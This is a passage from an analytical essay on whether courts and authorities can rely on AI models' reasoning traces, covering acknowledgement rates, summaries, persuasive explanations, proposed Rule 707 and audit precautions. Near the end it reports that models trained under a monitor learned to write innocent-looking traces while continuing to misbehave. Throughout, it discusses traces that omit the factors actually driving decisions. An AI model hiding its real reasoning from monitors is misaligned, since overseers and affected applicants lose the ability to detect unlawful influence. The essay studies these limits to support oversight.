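If traces mentioned nationality in 90% of the cases where it influenced the decision, its absence from a trace would lower the probability of influence to about 1.1%. At 25%, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability would still be 7.7%.

The starting probability that nationality decided a refusal matters as much as the acknowledgement rate. In the invented reruns of the parent's file, nationality decided between 23% and 47% of the refusals. With an acknowledgement rate of 40%, a trace that doesn't mention nationality would lower that range only to between 15% and 35%. The judge needs both the starting probability and the acknowledgement rate, but she can't get either from the trace itself.

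The absence of acknowledgements is better evidence in a large batch of files. If nationality had changed 100 of 1,000 decisions, and each of those 100 traces had an independent 40% chance of acknowledging it, an auditor would almost certainly find some acknowledgements, so finding none would suggest that nationality seldom mattered. But if the chance for this particular factor were only 2%, the auditor would still have a 13% chance of finding none.

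### Why rates from hint tests may not apply in court

Hint tests are the obvious source for a real acknowledgement rate, but they differ from court cases. Researchers plant a conspicuous remark, such as a professor's opinion, which a trace can easily repeat. In a court case, nationality may be one field in a long form, or may affect the model through a surname. The planted remarks usually point to a wrong answer, whereas an unlawful factor can push a decision towards a result that looks legally correct. This matters because DeepSeek-R1 seldom acknowledged helpful hints.

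The instructions differ too, since a municipality would probably tell its model to apply section 87 and ignore everything else. This might make the model less sensitive to nationality, or it might only make the trace sound more legal. A test on science questions can't show which. Young's results also depended heavily on whether the classifier counted every mention of a hint or only mentions that gave it as a reason. A court that asks about the grounds of a decision needs the narrower count.

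### Discarded thoughts and striking sentences

The opposite mistake is to treat everything in the trace as a ground for the decision. Suppose an American agency refuses a benefit and its model's trace includes the sentence "The budget is almost exhausted, but the statute does not make that relevant." The applicant's lawyer quotes the first half and argues that the agency's stated reason is contrived, as in the census case. But the sentence may be like the draft judgments that a reporting judge at the French Court of Cassation prepares for opposite outcomes, which nobody would treat as the court's reasons.

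In the nationality example, suppose a fifth of the 900 unaffected traces also mention nationality in passing. An auditor would then find 220 traces that mention it, but nationality would have changed the outcome in only 40 of them, or 18%.

The judge should not assume that the second half of the budget sentence is true either, because a model can write that it is ignoring something and still be influenced by it. A tester could check for this by removing the budget figures from the file and running the model again. Deleting only the sentence from the trace would be a weaker test, since the model would still have the figures in its input.

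Readers can also mistake the most dramatic step for the decisive one. Suppose an English judge uses a model to help draft her judgment on the printing machine, and the trace contains the sentence "Wait, the buyer used the machine for three weeks before complaining," followed by two pages of discussion. On appeal, the seller argues that the delay was critical to the decision and that the judgment should have dealt with it properly. But Du and colleagues found that the steps that change the outcome are hard to spot by reading, and the sentence about the delay may have had no effect on it.

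### Summaries and average rates

A lender ordered to disclose its model's reasoning might hand the court a paragraph headed "Reasoning". If that paragraph is a displayed summary, a topic missing from it may have been in the trace and dropped by the model that wrote the summary. Lawyers could misread the omission because they are used to hearing transcripts, where a missing topic usually means that nobody raised it. Suppose traces acknowledge nationality in 40% of the cases where it influenced the decision, and summaries keep half of those acknowledgements. Summaries then include it in only 20% of those cases, and a summary that omits it lowers the probability of influence only from 10% to 8.2%.

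A judge could also misread an average rate. A supplier's expert might testify that the model's traces mention outside influences 90% of the time. That rate covers only files in which an outside influence affected the outcome, and it does not give the probability that the parent's file is one of them. The judge would therefore be wrong to conclude that this trace is 90% likely to be complete.

Research on risk assessment tools, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, shows how an overall success rate can mislead. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, *Man and Machine*). Similarly, an auditor who declared all 1,000 files free of discrimination without reading them would be correct on about 900 files. An auditor who read every trace and flagged the 40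 that named nationality would be correct on about 940, but would miss 60% of the affected people.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that very few validation studies measure calibration. A risk tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it rates as 10% likely to reoffend actually do so. A court would need a similar figure for traces, namely how often reruns show an influence in files whose traces mention none.

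### The model's trace and the official's reasons

An authority might also offer a trace as evidence that an official considered the case. In *Carrascalao*, the Australian minister gave no evidence of how he had decided. A minister with an AI system could produce twenty careful pages about each man, but they would show only that the model had generated them. The model may even generate the trace after the decision, as when judges in the Pakistani experiment asked only for help with the text.

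This mistake can also harm the authority. If the trace contains an offensive remark about Polish families, but the caseworker studied the medical file and formed her own view, the remark was not her reason. Judges who use risk assessment tools often override them, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so a court should not assume that the person who signed a decision shared the system's grounds. In the humanities grants case, there was good evidence that DOGE staff had adopted ChatGPT's grounds, but it came from documents and testimony about their conduct.

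### How explanations affect their readers

Knowing about these mistakes may not be enough to avoid them, because explanations can change how readers judge an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people recruited online. Each participant made 20 judgments, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, and some also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

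The explanations made participants follow the model more often but did not make them more accurate. Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in reliance over the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected the most persuasive ones to have the largest effect. The mildly persuasive explanations came close to significance, and the effect was weaker for the extreme ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the model was wrong.

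The result for neutral explanations is the most worrying for courts, because legal drafts usually have a sober tone. But the participants were not judges, and the task was not legal. They also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. GPT-4o gave its prediction before explaining it, so the explanations were post-hoc rationales and the experiment did not test reasoning traces.

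Courts might hope to avoid human weaknesses by having a second model check the first one's reasoning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied 14 AI judges, with no human judges involved in these results. The models assessed answers to questions about images such as medical scans and charts. They saw each answer alone and then with different kinds of explanation:

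| What the AI judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With an ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With a chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the AI judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because they also accepted more right answers, so a court that looked only at accuracy could miss a large drop in the number of errors caught. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as ordinary justifications. Generic text that offered no specific support for the answer made the AI judges slightly stricter, so the effect seems to come from the content of the explanation and not merely from its presence.

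Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so choosing the model carefully may help. Warning the models to be cautious or having them solve the question first gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

Evidence from real courts is more reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. But most of these tools use older statistical formulas to calculate a score from a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would respond to several pages of fluent reasoning.

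### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused

An explanation can also mislead by giving a true reason that is not the only one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. The explanation from Google's Gemma-4-12B cited the correct regulation but mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

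A refusal may have several minimal sets of facts behind it, each enough on its own to justify it. According to the study, acting on an explanation can reverse the refusal only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every set that the applicant may change without asking for something else. In the family's case, one set contains the assets and another contains the home, so acting on an explanation that cites only the assets would not reverse the refusal.

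Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models, covering 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, four from computer access control and three from US benefits law. The study did not measure how applicants responded. For 37% of the explanations that fully covered one true reason, an applicant who changed everything cited would still have been refused. The strongest commercial models did much better. When a refusal had several reasons, their explanations could lead to a successful application in 92% to 99% of cases. Most reasoning models still had trouble when four or more independent reasons applied.

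The researcher sampled refusals from all possible combinations of facts, so the study does not show how often real applicants face several grounds for refusal at once. Its results on checking explanations are more useful to a judge. AI reviewers approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but a strong model detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this kind of usefulness utility and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

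A judge could make the same mistake as the family. If she finds that the child's asthma is serious and sends the case back, the municipality might refuse again because the child doesn't need care at home. The trace might not cover that condition, since one ground was enough for a refusal. The judge should ask the municipality whether the parent would receive the compensation if the asthma were serious.

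### Records, cross-examination and court-appointed experts

Courts that review a written record are most likely to read too much into omissions and summaries. A trace saved before the decision looks like other documents in the file, and a judge may assume that it shows what the agency considered. Rerunning the model is the best check, but this usually happens after the decision and so falls outside the record. An American agency might also argue that it may leave the trace out of the record because it is deliberative material.

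Cross-examination, the main way of testing evidence in common law trials, encourages lawyers to look for discarded thoughts and striking sentences. A lawyer can read "the budget is almost exhausted" aloud and ask for an explanation from the caseworker, who did not write it and cannot know why it is there. Questioning the model would not help much, because its answer would be a post-hoc rationale and models can give way when a user objects, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. The lawyer could obtain a concession that impresses the judge but does not help explain the refusal.

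Civil law courts more often appoint their own expert, as the Vienna court did in the phone contract case. Such an expert can obtain the raw trace, rerun the model and examine trade secrets under the court's control. But the judge may adopt a single average rate without realising how much it depends on how the expert counted acknowledgements. Opposing experts would probably show the court rival figures, whereas a single expert might report only one. A court-appointed expert still seems the best of the three, provided the parties can question the choice of method and propose further reruns.

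### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts have no evidence rule written for AI output. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. That rule does not clearly apply when the witness only ran the system and cannot explain the result. Proposed Rule 707 would cover that case.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comments closed in February 2026. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had revised the draft but did not recommend action yet. The new version would need another round of public comment. LCJ,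 an advocacy group, says in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. The committee met in Boston on 15 October, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*.

Rule 707 is therefore still a proposal. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

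The revised draft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output:

- helps the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies them reliably to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether anyone has tested the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access.

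These checks would be useful for reasoning traces, as long as the court tested what the trace was offered to prove. Suppose a lender offers a trace to prove that its model rejected an applicant because of her debts. Evidence that the model predicts defaults accurately would not show that its traces accurately reflect why it rejects people. The lender would need tests of the traces themselves on similar loan applications. Hint tests on quiz questions would hardly be similar enough. If the lender offered the trace only to show what text the system had saved at 10:02, the reliability of the model's reasoning would matter much less.

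The rule would also leave large gaps because it concerns evidence presented at trial. It would not obviously apply to a court reviewing an agency's record or to a judge who consults a chatbot while writing her judgment.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Extending it would prevent a police officer from simply testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, though the usual exceptions could still let some AI statements in. Furman reports the committee's view that the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Some exceptions would also be awkward to apply. Courts admit certain statements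 against a speaker's own interest because people seldom invent things that harm themselves, but a model faces no comparable harm when it writes "I was influenced by her nationality".

Ontario's draft rules focus more on the prompt. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid. Because prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, judges would decide whether to order their disclosure, but a court might exclude the evidence of a party that withheld them. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, gives the example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second prompt could produce an answer much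 less favourable to the employee. A court that saw only the reasoning trace might attribute the result to the employee's record when much of it came from the wording of the prompt.

### What traces can still reveal

Traces are better for exposing faults than for ruling them out. In the first nationality example, the 40 traces that name nationality identify 40 people whose letters might have looked lawful. Even if many other traces mention nationality harmlessly, a mention raises the probability of influence from 10% to 18%, which is a good reason to rerun the file. No experiment is needed if the trace records a 12-day hospital stay as 2 days and the refusal letter repeats the mistake, because the parent can prove the error with the hospital's records.

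A judge can therefore treat a suspicious passage as a reason to investigate, while giving little weight to the absence of one. But if authorities face consequences only when a trace mentions something unlawful, they have an incentive to buy systems whose traces never do. Models trained under a monitor have already learned to write innocent-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. Audits must therefore also cover some files whose traces look clean.

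Courts and authorities could take the following precautions:

- The authority reruns a random sample of files with unlawful factors changed, including files with unremarkable traces. It repeats this when the supplier changes the model.
- For each decision, it keeps the prompt, the documents, the model version, the settings and the output. It also keeps the raw trace if the supplier provides one, and labels any summary as a summary.
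- The official writes down her main findings before opening the draft. Lauwers cites research suggesting that people who start with AI often cannot explain their answer minutes later, and says he has seen the same in lawyers questioned in court.
- A party that relies on a trace says what it is supposed to prove, and gives the other side or a court-appointed expert enough access to test that claim.
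- If a court screens traces with a second model, it plants known errors among them and counts how many the model catches.

Rerunning every file would be excessive for small, routine decisions, and a random sample would cost much less. When someone makes a specific and plausible claim of discrimination, the court should order reruns of that person's file.

The authority may no longer be able to run the same model, or may have kept only a summary. In *Barel*, the French Conseil d'État accepted the candidates' account after the minister failed to produce their files. A court could similarly accept a claimant's account if the authority chose a system nobody can test and then relied on its trace to prove that nationality played no part.
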